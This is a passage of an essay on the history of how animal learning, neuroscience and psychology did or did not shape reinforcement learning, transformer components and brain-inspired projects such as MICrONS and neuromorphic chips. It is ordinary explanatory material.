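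Barto says in the interview that their algorithm is "based on animal learning theory, where predictors of reward act as reward themselves". Psychologists call such a predictor a secondary reinforcer. Money is the usual example, since people work for it only because of what it can buy. In the worked example, the delay is a secondary reinforcer for the tone.

Gershman thinks animal experiments inspired the temporal-difference algorithm only in a fairly weak sense. Sutton and Barto published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on the same subject in 1990. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the algorithm. If the experiments had strongly inspired it, Gershman argues, Sutton and Barto should have found it by 1981. Their understanding of the engineering problem had changed by 1990, which gave them a better theory of conditioning.

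The dates show that the experiments were not sufficient, but they could still have been necessary. The 1981 model was closer to the later algorithm than Gershman's argument suggests. It learned from the change between one prediction and the next, and Sutton and Barto count it as an early form of temporal-difference learning. But it lumped the reward together with the prediction, and Sutton and Barto had not yet worked out exactly what the learner should predict. They seem to have drawn on psychology for the idea of learning from successive predictions and on engineering for the precise definition of what to predict.

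Better support for Gershman's conclusion comes from people who reached similar methods without studying animals. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, published in 1959, adjusted its assessment of a position to agree with its assessment of later ones. Samuel did not mention animal learning and apparently got the idea from Claude Shannon's proposals for computer chess. Ian Witten published the simplest version of the temporal-difference rule in 1977, as part of an automatic controller, but Sutton and Barto came across his paper only in 1981. So AI researchers would probably have found the method eventually without research on animal learning, but the people who turned it into a research field drew on that research.

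Their algorithm also produced a new prediction for psychology, that Kamin's blocking effect should disappear if the added cue starts earlier than the familiar one, because value moves to the earliest reliable predictor. James Kehoe and his colleagues tested this on rabbits in 1987 and confirmed it.

### The other parent

Reinforcement learning also descends from optimal control, the study of how to steer a system so as to get the best total result. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed a method for such problems called dynamic programming. Suppose the quickest route from Leeds to London goes through Leicester. The journey time must then equal the time to Leicester plus the quickest time from Leicester to London. Similarly, if a learner always acts as well as possible and chance plays no part, the value of each situation must satisfy:

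*V*(*s*ₜ) = *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁)

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the two sides of this equation. Dynamic programming generally needs a full description of how the world responds to each action, but a temporal-difference learner can reduce the error using only its own experience. Chris Watkins fully combined the two approaches in 1989 with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. DeepMind later used Q-learning to play Atari video games.

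Sutton and Barto readily credit both animal learning research and control theory as origins of reinforcement learning. In Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992), *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, they presented the subject to control engineers as a branch of their own field. Other writers often mention only one origin. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) attributes temporal-difference learning to experiments on conditioning, while Grimaldi stresses control theory and dynamic programming. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* more accurately describes psychologists and applied mathematicians working on similar ideas at the same time.

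Psychology therefore did more than loosely inspire reinforcement learning, at least in Sutton and Barto's version. They knew about secondary reinforcement, built their algorithm around it and kept it in the finished design. But it is not always needed for good performance. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go in 2017, learned to evaluate positions from the final results of its games rather than from its own later predictions.

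Neuroscience contributed much less. The clearest example is the eligibility trace, a temporary record of which connections were recently active, so that a delayed reward can still change them. Klopf conjectured that synapses have this property, but experimenters found good evidence of something similar in the brain only decades later.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues in Switzerland recorded the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine across large areas of the brain. At first these cells fired a burst when the monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound predicted juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, they fired below their normal rate at about the time it was due.

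Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted these recordings as temporal-difference errors in a 1997 paper in *Science*. After long training, the tone and the delay are both worth 1. The monkey cannot tell when the tone will come, so its arrival raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, an error of +1, which accounts for the burst. The reward then produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, which accounts for the silence. If the experimenter withholds the reward, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, which accounts for the dip.

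Barto points out in the interview that these data did not exist when he and Sutton developed the algorithm. The two fields converged, and neuroscience benefited most. Sutton calls this perhaps the greatest interaction ever between engineering and the science of the brain.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues repeated a version of Kamin's experiment with rats and a food reward, and used light to switch on dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats now learned about the added cue, as they should if the artificial burst acted as a surprise.

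Distributional reinforcement learning gave neuroscientists another prediction to test. An ordinary temporal-difference learner estimates only the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind had a program learn the range of possible rewards and their probabilities, which improved its scores on Atari games.

One way to do this is to use many predictors, some of which learn more from good surprises and others more from bad ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 2 or 10 with equal probability. A balanced predictor settles at the average, 6. A predictor that gives good surprises three times as much weight as bad ones settles at 8, where the upward pull of 3 × (10 − 8) equals the downward pull of 8 − 2. One with the opposite bias settles at 4. Together, these predictions contain information about the spread of rewards that the average leaves out.

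Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in dopamine neurons recorded at Harvard University from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. If every neuron signalled an error relative to the same average, all of them should have switched from a dip to a burst at about the same amount, but they did not. A medium-sized reward produced a burst in some neurons, as if it were better than predicted, and a dip in others, as if it were worse. The neurons with higher predictions also tended to respond more strongly to rewards above their prediction than to rewards below it. DeepMind had developed the method to improve its programs, so this was another case of convergence.

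### Is the dopamine theory right?

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues published the most direct recent challenge to the prediction-error account of dopamine in *Science* in 2022. They proposed that an animal which receives a reward looks back for the reward's likely cause, and that dopamine signals which events have causes worth learning. In one experiment, they gave mice sugar water at random times without warning. The dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, although a prediction error should have stayed the same or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

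Lechen Qian, Gershman and colleagues defended the older theory in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. They taught mice that a smell predicted water, then added extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the smell fell when the extra water came without warning, but not when another smell came before it. Jeong's model could not explain this difference. A temporal-difference model could, if it represented the waiting time between trials suitably.

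That condition is a weakness, because theorists can make the theory fit many results by choosing how the animal represents its situation. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection. They trained neural networks with temporal-difference learning and found that the networks developed similar representations without being given them.

Luke Coddington and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that dopamine sets how fast mice learn from their actions, rather than acting as the error signal. But their alternative also came from reinforcement learning, and used a type of algorithm that improves behaviour directly instead of first learning values.

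The prediction-error theory still explains much of what dopamine neurons do, though probably not all of it. Engineers adopted temporal-difference learning before anyone connected it with dopamine, and it would work just as well if the connection turned out to be wrong.

### Did experience replay come from the hippocampus?

A program that uses experience replay stores records of what it did and what happened, then trains on them repeatedly. In *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) say that research on the hippocampus and the neocortex inspired networks that learn this way. They cite a 1995 theory in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly. Mixing old memories with new ones keeps the new ones from overwriting what the neocortex has already learned.

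But experience replay is older than that theory. Lin (1991) introduced it in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* as one of three ways to speed up existing algorithms, along with learning a model of the world for planning and taking lessons from a teacher. Lin tested all three on a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid enemies. The best-known evidence that rats' hippocampal cells replay the day's activity during sleep came in 1994, though David Marr had speculated about a similar transfer of memories in the early 1970s.

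Lin's work was closely related to Dyna, Sutton's 1990 design in which a program learns a model of its world and practises on simulated experiences. Sutton based the theory of Dyna on dynamic programming.

The biological explanation became popular through DeepMind's Atari program. The first paper on the program, in 2013, credited Lin for experience replay and did not mention the brain. The better-known version in *Nature* in 2015 called the technique "biologically inspired" and cited research on the hippocampus as well as Lin. By then the authors included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both done research on the hippocampus. Although they did not supply the method, they may well have given DeepMind more confidence in it.

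Replay mattered to the program, which scored about 317 points in the game Breakout with replay and 10 without it. The benefit came partly from choosing stored moments at random, because successive frames are so alike that training on them in order makes learning unstable. Random mixing has something in common with the 1995 theory, but it differs from the replay that neuroscientists have recorded in rats, which often runs through a sequence of places in order, forwards or backwards.

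DeepMind's next improvement, announced in 2015 by Tom Schaul and his colleagues, was to replay the most surprising moments more often, which beat random replay in 41 of 49 games. They mentioned evidence that rats also replay some experiences more than others, but they built mainly on an older planning method that updates the most important estimates first. In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw applied the same idea to animals, using a version of Dyna to work out which memories would most improve an animal's future choices. Their model reproduced many of the patterns of replay recorded in rats.

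## Where did the parts of today's language models come from?

Image recognition and reinforcement learning both have roots in animal experiments, but language models can't be traced to any single experiment of that kind. Engineers built them from about a dozen parts, which different people had invented for different reasons, so the origin of each part has to be judged separately.

A large language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

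### Backpropagation

Suppose a tiny network has one input, one hidden neuron (a neuron between input and output) and one output. The input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the hidden neuron outputs 2 and the network outputs 6. The right answer is 5, so the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by twice as much, because the hidden neuron outputs 2. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times as much, because the second weight multiplies the change by 3. Backpropagation multiplies these rates by the error, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the second weight and 1 × 3 = 3 for the first. It works backwards from the output to calculate such a number for every weight, and the program then changes each weight in proportion to its number.

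Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, and several people discovered it independently. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, control theorists knew a very similar method in the 1950s, and Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. Neither version came from the study of brains.

Paul Werbos's version did have a source in psychology. Werbos writes on his blog, drpauljohn (2025), that he took the idea from Freud, who thought that if a learned association runs from one neuron to another, "psychic energy" flows back the other way. But psychic energy was Freud's speculation, and nobody had observed it. The National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* adds that he wanted a method a brain could plausibly use, and links the work to his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. Liu reports that Werbos struggled to publish the method until about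 1982.

The version of backpropagation that caught on came from the psychologist David Rumelhart, who worked it out in San Diego in 1981 or 1982 without knowing about the other versions. Hinton told Radical Ventures that Rumelhart extended an existing rule for networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Hinton urged him to start from a measure of total error and derive the changes that would reduce it. Hinton told the writer Martin Ford that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation are "completely wrong".

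Rumelhart and Hinton were trying to explain human thought, but they did not get backpropagation from evidence about the brain. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams warned in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that the method in its current form "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". James McClelland says in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) that nobody ever thought it was.

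Crick pointed out that nerve fibres normally carry signals one way, and the tiny network shows another problem with backpropagation in the brain. We needed the second weight to work out the first weight's share of the error. A brain could send errors back along separate fibres, but each backward connection would have to be as strong as the corresponding forward one, and biologists know of no mechanism that would keep the two equal. The brain would also have to remember each neuron's activity until the error arrived.

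In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even if the errors travel back through fixed random weights instead of exact copies of the forward weights. But two years later Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap, Hinton and others found that this and other more brain-like methods did much worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition task.

McClelland thinks backpropagation is also partly why language models need so much text. If a model reads that John likes coffee with cream and honey, it may become slightly less likely to predict "sugar" after "cream and" for everyone, when it should have changed its prediction only for John. It then needs many more examples to correct the error.

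### Words as patterns of activity

Hinton told Ford that his main contribution was showing that backpropagation can learn distributed representations. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons stands for a word or concept, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated this with two family trees, one English and one Italian, that had the same shape and 24 members in total. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", the network had to output the names of Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input contained no information about who resembled whom. The information about each person had to pass through a layer of only six neurons. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one of these six neurons mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the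 branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four facts left out of training.

Language models use the same idea on a much larger scale. Each token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, which training adjusts until tokens with similar uses have similar lists.

This part came out of cognitive science. The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* shows that Hinton presented his paper on the subject at the Cognitive Science Society's 1986 conference. But no particular finding seems to have dictated the design. McClelland and Rumelhart had earlier built a model of reading in which each letter and each word had its own neuron, and it reproduced the results of experiments on people quite well. Hinton then suggested giving up that scheme. Those results cannot have forced the change, since the old scheme already fitted them, so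 it is fairer to say that cognitive science loosely inspired the design.

### Predicting the next word

Predicting the next word began as an engineering task. In 1948, Claude Shannon used the statistics of English to generate imitation sentences as part of his theory of communication. In the 1970s, engineers at IBM used next-word probabilities to help computers choose between words that sound alike.

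Jeffrey Elman, who studied language at the University of California, San Diego, used the task to test how much a network could learn about the structure of a language from word order alone (*Finding Structure in Time*, 1990). Many linguists thought that learners need a lot of innate knowledge to work out this structure from the words they hear. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman ran the sentences together without breaks and gave each word an arbitrary code, unrelated to its meaning or grammar.

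Elman's network received one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. It was recurrent, meaning that at each step it also received a copy of its hidden neurons' activity from the step before. This copy, held in "context units", gave the network a memory. After six passes through the text, Elman averaged the hidden activity for each word and grouped words with similar averages. The groups separated nouns from verbs. Among the nouns, they separated living things from objects, people from animals, and breakable things from food.

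Elman's experiment showed that word order contains more information about word classes than a sceptic might expect, at least in a toy language. He trained the network to predict the next word because it has to pick up patterns that unfold over time to do this well. He did not claim that children learn by guessing the next word, and when describing a similar experiment with letters, he wrote that "prediction is not the major goal of the language learner".

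Both cognitive scientists and engineers soon used the design. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) reported at the second NIPS conference that it could learn to recognise strings from a simple artificial grammar perfectly. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues combined next-word prediction with distributed representations on ordinary text, though without recurrence, and in 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used Elman's network for speech recognition. So a network built to study the mind is among the ancestors of today's language models, although they no longer use it and their task of predicting what comes next was Shannon's.

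### How attention began

Attention started as a fix for translation software. In the systems of early 2014, one recurrent network read a sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. The list could not hold all the information in a long sentence. One such system translated the beginning of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients well, but near the end it mistranslated the doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health.

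The translation system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept a separate list of numbers for each word of the original sentence. Before writing each word of the translation, it used a small network to score how relevant each original word was. It then converted the scores into weights that added up to 1 and took a weighted average of the lists. When translating "the man" as "l'homme", for example, it could use "man" to choose the French for "the". This method raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations.

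Dzmitry Bahdanau later explained the idea's origin in an email that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in December 2024. Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory and doubted that a sentence could be crammed into one list. He first imagined two cursors, one moving through the original and one through the translation, but he had only five weeks left, too little time to implement the mathematics. He tried moving both cursors in step, which worked but seemed inelegant. Then he thought of letting the network learn where to put the cursor in the original. He said this was partly inspired by translation exercises at school, in which he had looked back and forth between the two texts.

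Kyunghyun Cho remembers Bahdanau arriving one morning and explaining the idea on paper, step by step. Cho sensed at once that it would work, according to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. Bahdanau had called the system RNNsearch, and he says Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last rounds of editing.

The study of minds contributed little to attention. A researcher's memory of how his eyes moved when he was a schoolboy suggested a direction, which makes attention a case of loose inspiration. Eyes rest on one place at a time, whereas the finished system spreads its weights over the whole sentence. It does this so that backpropagation can calculate how a slight change in each score would have affected the error, which is much harder if the system jumps to a single word.

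Attention would probably have been invented without the school exercises. Bahdanau recalled that about six weeks later he saw the same mechanism in a paper by Alex Graves of DeepMind, who had instead used it in a neural network that could read from and write to a separate memory. Statisticians had been using weighted averages of this general kind since 1964 to draw smooth curves through scattered data.

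Others give psychology more credit. Huckins, in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, says that transformers "trace their genealogy to attention research in psychology". This is a reasonable description of some earlier vision systems, such as the network Hugo Larochelle and Hinton built in 2010, which examined an image through a series of glimpses, each sharp only at the centre, like human vision. But Bahdanau's account mentions no such research, and the 2014 paper uses "attention" only as an intuitive description of a calculation it has already explained. Grimaldi, who wants AI to learn more from neuroscience, also accepts that the attention in transformers was not derived from brain circuits.

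### What the transformer removed

Attention predates the transformer, as Gundersen points out in *A History of Large Language Models* (2025). Bahdanau's system had used it to connect two recurrent networks. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the transformer by removing the recurrent networks and relying on attention to carry information between words. They also did without the convolutions that some competing systems used.

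A transformer calculates three lists of numbers for each token. The query represents what information would be useful for the token, the key represents what kind of information it offers, and the value is that information. The model scores how well a query matches a key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose one token's query is (1, 0), and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the second is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. To turn the scores into weights, the model raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The weights are 2.718 ÷ 3.718 = 0.73 and 1 ÷ 3.718 = 0.27. If the two tokens' values are 10 and 20, the result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

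The full formula does this for every token at once:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain all the queries, keys and values, softmax converts scores to weights, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key. In the example *d*ₖ is 2, so dividing by its square root would make the weights more even, at 0.67 and 0.33. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, which can produce large scores. They suspected that without the division one token would often get nearly all the weight, and backpropagation would then give the model hardly any signal to learn from.

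The transformer's designers removed recurrence mainly for speed. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network cannot calculate each state until it has the previous one. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, even on a chip that can do many calculations at once. During training, a transformer processes all the positions at once. It also connects distant words directly, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve information from the first word through every step in between. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 tokens require a million comparisons and 2,000 require four million.

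Vaswani and colleagues trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. It beat the best previous score for English-to-German translation by more than two points. None of the reasons they gave for the design concerned the brain.

Without recurrence, the model could not tell "am I" from "I am", so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position. In 1990, Elman had considered presenting a whole sequence at once but decided against it. He doubted that brains store up their input in this way, and he pointed out that a pattern looks quite different to such a network if it starts two places later. Vaswani and colleagues built their position markers from sine and cosine waves partly so that the model could easily learn relative positions. This deals with Elman's second objection, but they were not concerned with whether brains store up input.

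### How unlike a brain is a transformer?

Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the essay in The Transmitter which argues that the brain has no "exclusive rights" to intelligence. The transformer is his main evidence, for three reasons:

- It has no recurrent connections, which the brain has in abundance, and so no internal working memory. The program has to feed the lengthening text back in for each new token.
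- It has no sense of time. Position markers tell it which word came first but not how long ago. ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program to do the waiting.
- It multiplies activity by activity. An ordinary layer multiplies activity by weights, which correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and the model calculates both afresh from the current text. Buonomano calls this "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons".

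The argument about memory is the most open to dispute. Each token a transformer produces becomes part of its next input, which forms a loop outside the network. McClelland considers the transformer's use of context brain-like, because earlier sentences remain available as if they were still in mind. He is comparing what transformers and brains achieve, while Buonomano is comparing their mechanisms. Some researchers have since proposed brain circuits that could do something like attention, but nobody used those proposals to design the transformer.

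Buonomano's conclusion is more modest than the essay's title might suggest. In *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he says he never meant that AI had disregarded neuroscience, and calls himself "agnostic" about whether AI needs neuroscience to advance further. He finds it remarkable that AI got so far without something as basic to the brain as continuous time.

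### The smaller parts

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft popularised it in 2015 because very deep networks were hard to train. In one of their tests, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on its training images. They gave no biological reason for the design. The idea had precedents. Liu finds a similar connection in a diagram in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, and Rumelhart and colleagues allowed connections to skip layers. In 2016 Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio argued that such networks resemble recurrent circuits in the visual cortex, which makes this a case of convergence.

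Normalisation keeps the activity in a layer within a steady range. In 2016, Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton introduced the version later used in the original transformer. It subtracts the layer's average activity from each value and divides the result by the spread of the layer's activity. The neuroscientist David Heeger had proposed in 1992 that cells in the visual cortex divide their responses by the combined activity of their neighbours. Researchers soon noticed the resemblance, though Ba, Kiros and Hinton had introduced their method to speed up training.

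The original transformer also used rectified units, which replace negative totals with zero, as in Fukushima's network. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio recommended them partly because real neurons are inactive most of the time. Many later language models use smoother alternatives. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several in 2020 but did not explain why the best ones worked.

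Writers disagree about which fact about neurons inspired dropout, but its designers mostly described other inspirations. Their 2014 paper compares it to sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up combinations of genes, so each gene has to be useful alongside many different others. Hinton also said the idea came to him at his bank, where the tellers kept changing. He guessed that the bank moved them around because employees would have to cooperate to commit fraud, and realised that removing random neurons might prevent similar conspiracies in a network.

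In a mixture of experts, a small network sends each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced the modern form in 1991. In a companion paper in the journal *Cognitive Science*, Jacobs, Jordan and Andrew Barto trained such a network to identify objects and locate them, two tasks that neuroscientists thought the brain handled in separate pathways. Shazeer and colleagues revived the method in 2017, but their aim was to make models larger without much more computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

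### Reasoning in steps and learning from preferences

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google improved a language model's arithmetic without changing its weights. They put eight examples with written-out steps before each question, and the model then wrote out its own steps. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. They motivated the method with the everyday experience of breaking a problem into parts, rather than with research such as Newell and Simon's recordings of students thinking aloud. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to produce much longer reasoning before they answer.

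Psychology made a more exact contribution to training on human preferences. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known version in 2017. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, a second network learns to give scores that predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to earn high scores. If outputs A and B have scores of *a* and *b*, the assumed probability that a person prefers A is:

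*P* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

With scores of 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.73, by the same arithmetic as in the attention example. Christiano and colleagues credited it to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and noted that it is a special case of a rule that the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard had developed to describe human choices. A theory of human behaviour therefore determined a specific detail of the design, although the engineers could have got the same formula from statistics alone. The theory describes the people who judge the model's answers, not how the model should think.

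| Part | Where its designers got it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Calculus and control theory; Freud, in Werbos's case | None, or loose inspiration for Werbos |
| Distributed word representations | Models of human thought | Loose inspiration |
| Next-word prediction | Communication theory and speech recognition | None |
| Attention | A translation problem and a memory of shifting gaze | Loose inspiration |
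| Residual connections | The difficulty of training deep networks | Convergence |
| Normalisation | The wish for faster training | Convergence |
| Rectified units | Firing rates, and later faster training | Derivation for Fukushima, loose inspiration since |
| Dropout | Evolution, bank tellers and perhaps noisy neurons | Loose inspiration at most |
| Mixture of experts | Specialised pathways, and later cheaper computation | Loose inspiration |
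| Step-by-step reasoning | Everyday experience of solving problems | Loose inspiration |
| Training on human preferences | Statistics and the psychology of choice | Derivation, for one formula |

### How much credit does an inspiration deserve?

Anna Bavaresco's point about publication bias, in the April 2026 post *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, is a reason not to read too much into the table entries that mention inspiration. The table includes only parts that survived, so it can show where successful ideas came from, but not how often ideas from brain research succeed.

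The transformer paper supports her point that success may depend on implementation details rather than on the inspiration. It reports work that Bahdanau's memory of his gaze could not have supplied. One of its eight contributors tested "countless model variants", according to a note on who did what. The training recipe steadily increased the size of the weight changes for the first 4,000 steps and then reduced it.

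Like Gershman, Bavaresco finds the term "brain-inspired" too vague. It could mean imitating the hippocampus or the visual cortex, which do very different things, and either could be imitated at the level of single cells, groups of cells or connections between regions. She compares many such claims to saying that aeroplanes are like birds. Her objection to the phrase is a good one, but it applies less to a documented history like Bahdanau's. We know what he remembered and what he built, so we can judge the connection between them without deciding what counts as brain-like.

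That kind of evidence is becoming scarce. OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture, size and training method out of the technical report it released with the model in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Other leading laboratories are now similarly secretive, so the verdicts in the table apply to published designs, including those of open models such as DeepSeek-V3, and may not hold for the best models of 2026.

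## What happened when people set out to improve AI with findings about brains and children?

Some researchers have set out to improve AI with findings about brains or children, unlike most of the engineers who built today's language models. Their record is useful because they usually stated their goals in advance.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in 2016 and spent about $100 million on it. Researchers were supposed to work out the cortex's algorithms from its wiring and activity, then use them to improve machine learning. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* recalls that in 1979 Francis Crick said it was impossible to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons.

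The MICrONS teams came very close. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched videos, then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. They published the main results in April 2025.

The project was a major success for neuroscience, but it has had little visible effect on AI. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* still only predicts a benefit to AI. Sebastian Seung, one of the project's scientists, spoke to The New York Times (2025) about more precise psychiatric drugs. SciTechDaily quotes Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, as expecting it to be a landmark for "brain foundation models", which are AI models of the brain.

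MICrONS did produce some attempts to improve AI. In 2019 Zhe Li, Tolias and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to treat two pictures as similar if a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. It coped better with noisy images than an ordinary network did. But the training used recordings of brain activity, not the wiring diagram that made the project so expensive. The researchers did find a general rule in the wiring, that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, but artificial networks trained on a simple task developed a similar pattern by themselves, so engineers had no need to copy it.

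Ankit Patel, who worked on the project, asked in a set of slides titled *Neuroscience → AI* (2023), "Why couldn't we make a bigger impact on AI?" The title slide is dated March 25, 2023, but the National Academies record dates the talk to March 25, 2024, so the slide's year is probably a mistake. The project's final papers had not yet appeared, though the team had released much of the data in 2021.

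Patel was asking about expensive experiments, not ideas from neuroscience, which cost little to test in software. He thought such experiments mattered much less to AI's progress than data and computing power. He admitted he could not prove the experiments were useless to AI, but wanted funders to be more sceptical of claims that they would help.

At the workshop, Joshua Gordon, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, asked whether AI researchers were already using new findings about the brain's dynamics. Patel replied that the wiring patterns neuroscientists find are rare in AI, probably because AI did not evolve under the same physical constraints. He thought the brain's ability to learn from few examples was a more promising subject.

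Meanwhile, AI has been very useful to people who map brains. MICrONS could not have traced so many cells without it, and Jain and Lichtman argue in *From Pixels to Minds* that AI will drive much of the field's further progress.

### Simulated brains and brain-like chips

The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. Its founders wanted to simulate the human brain in detail, and expected the work to lead to medical treatments and new kinds of computers.

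*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) compares predictions neuroscientists made in 2014 with what happened. Mineault thinks the Human Brain Project suffered from an unwieldy consortium of more than 100 institutions and from the promises of its leader, Henry Markram. In 2009 Markram had told a TED audience that if his earlier simulation project succeeded, he would send a hologram of a simulated brain to address them in ten years. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly towards building databases and software for neuroscientists. Viktor Jirsa told the National Academies workshop that this infrastructure, called EBRAINS, was the project's key outcome. As EBRAINS's chief science officer, Jirsa has reason to present the project favourably, but he did not name an advance in AI.

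Mineault also thinks simulation was the wrong place to start. The modellers needed details of the insides of cells that nobody had measured, often because the tools didn't exist. He quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who warned in 2014 that putting all these details into a huge simulation was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes. By contrast, the Allen Institute planned to catalogue the brain's cells and connections and largely did so, which shows that a large neuroscience project can meet its own goals, whether or not it helps AI.

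The Human Brain Project's most direct contribution to computing was its support for neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of nervous systems. One of its machines was SpiNNaker, a computer at the University of Manchester with a million processors. Oliver Rhodes, who works on such systems there, explains the two main principles in Scallan's *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (2026). First, a neuron does nothing until it receives a spike (a brief electrical pulse), so a processor can sleep until one arrives. Second, a brain stores information in the connections that use it. An ordinary computer uses a lot of energy moving data between its memory and its processor, and a chip that keeps the two together can avoid much of this.

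Rhodes says this hardware restricts which algorithms people can run on it, and results from Intel's Loihi chip show that the benefit depends heavily on the algorithm. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of experiments with the chip. Ordinary deep networks, the kind people most want to run, gained little or nothing from running on Loihi, but some networks designed around spikes and feedback used far less time and energy than conventional methods.

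IBM avoided this problem by dropping the spikes. Its 2014 chip, TrueNorth, used them, but NorthPole, which the same group announced in 2023, runs ordinary networks and keeps only one idea from the brain, which is to put memory beside the processors. On a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed about 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. The brain-inspired layout therefore helped a great deal with efficiency, even without spikes, the most obviously brain-like feature, but most AI in 2026 still runs on GPUs and other conventional chips.

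### Learning without forgetting

If engineers train a network to recognise cats and then train it only on dogs, it may forget cats, because the second round of training changes weights it used to recognise them. To deal with this, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2017 to develop AI that could keep learning while in use and build on what it already knew.

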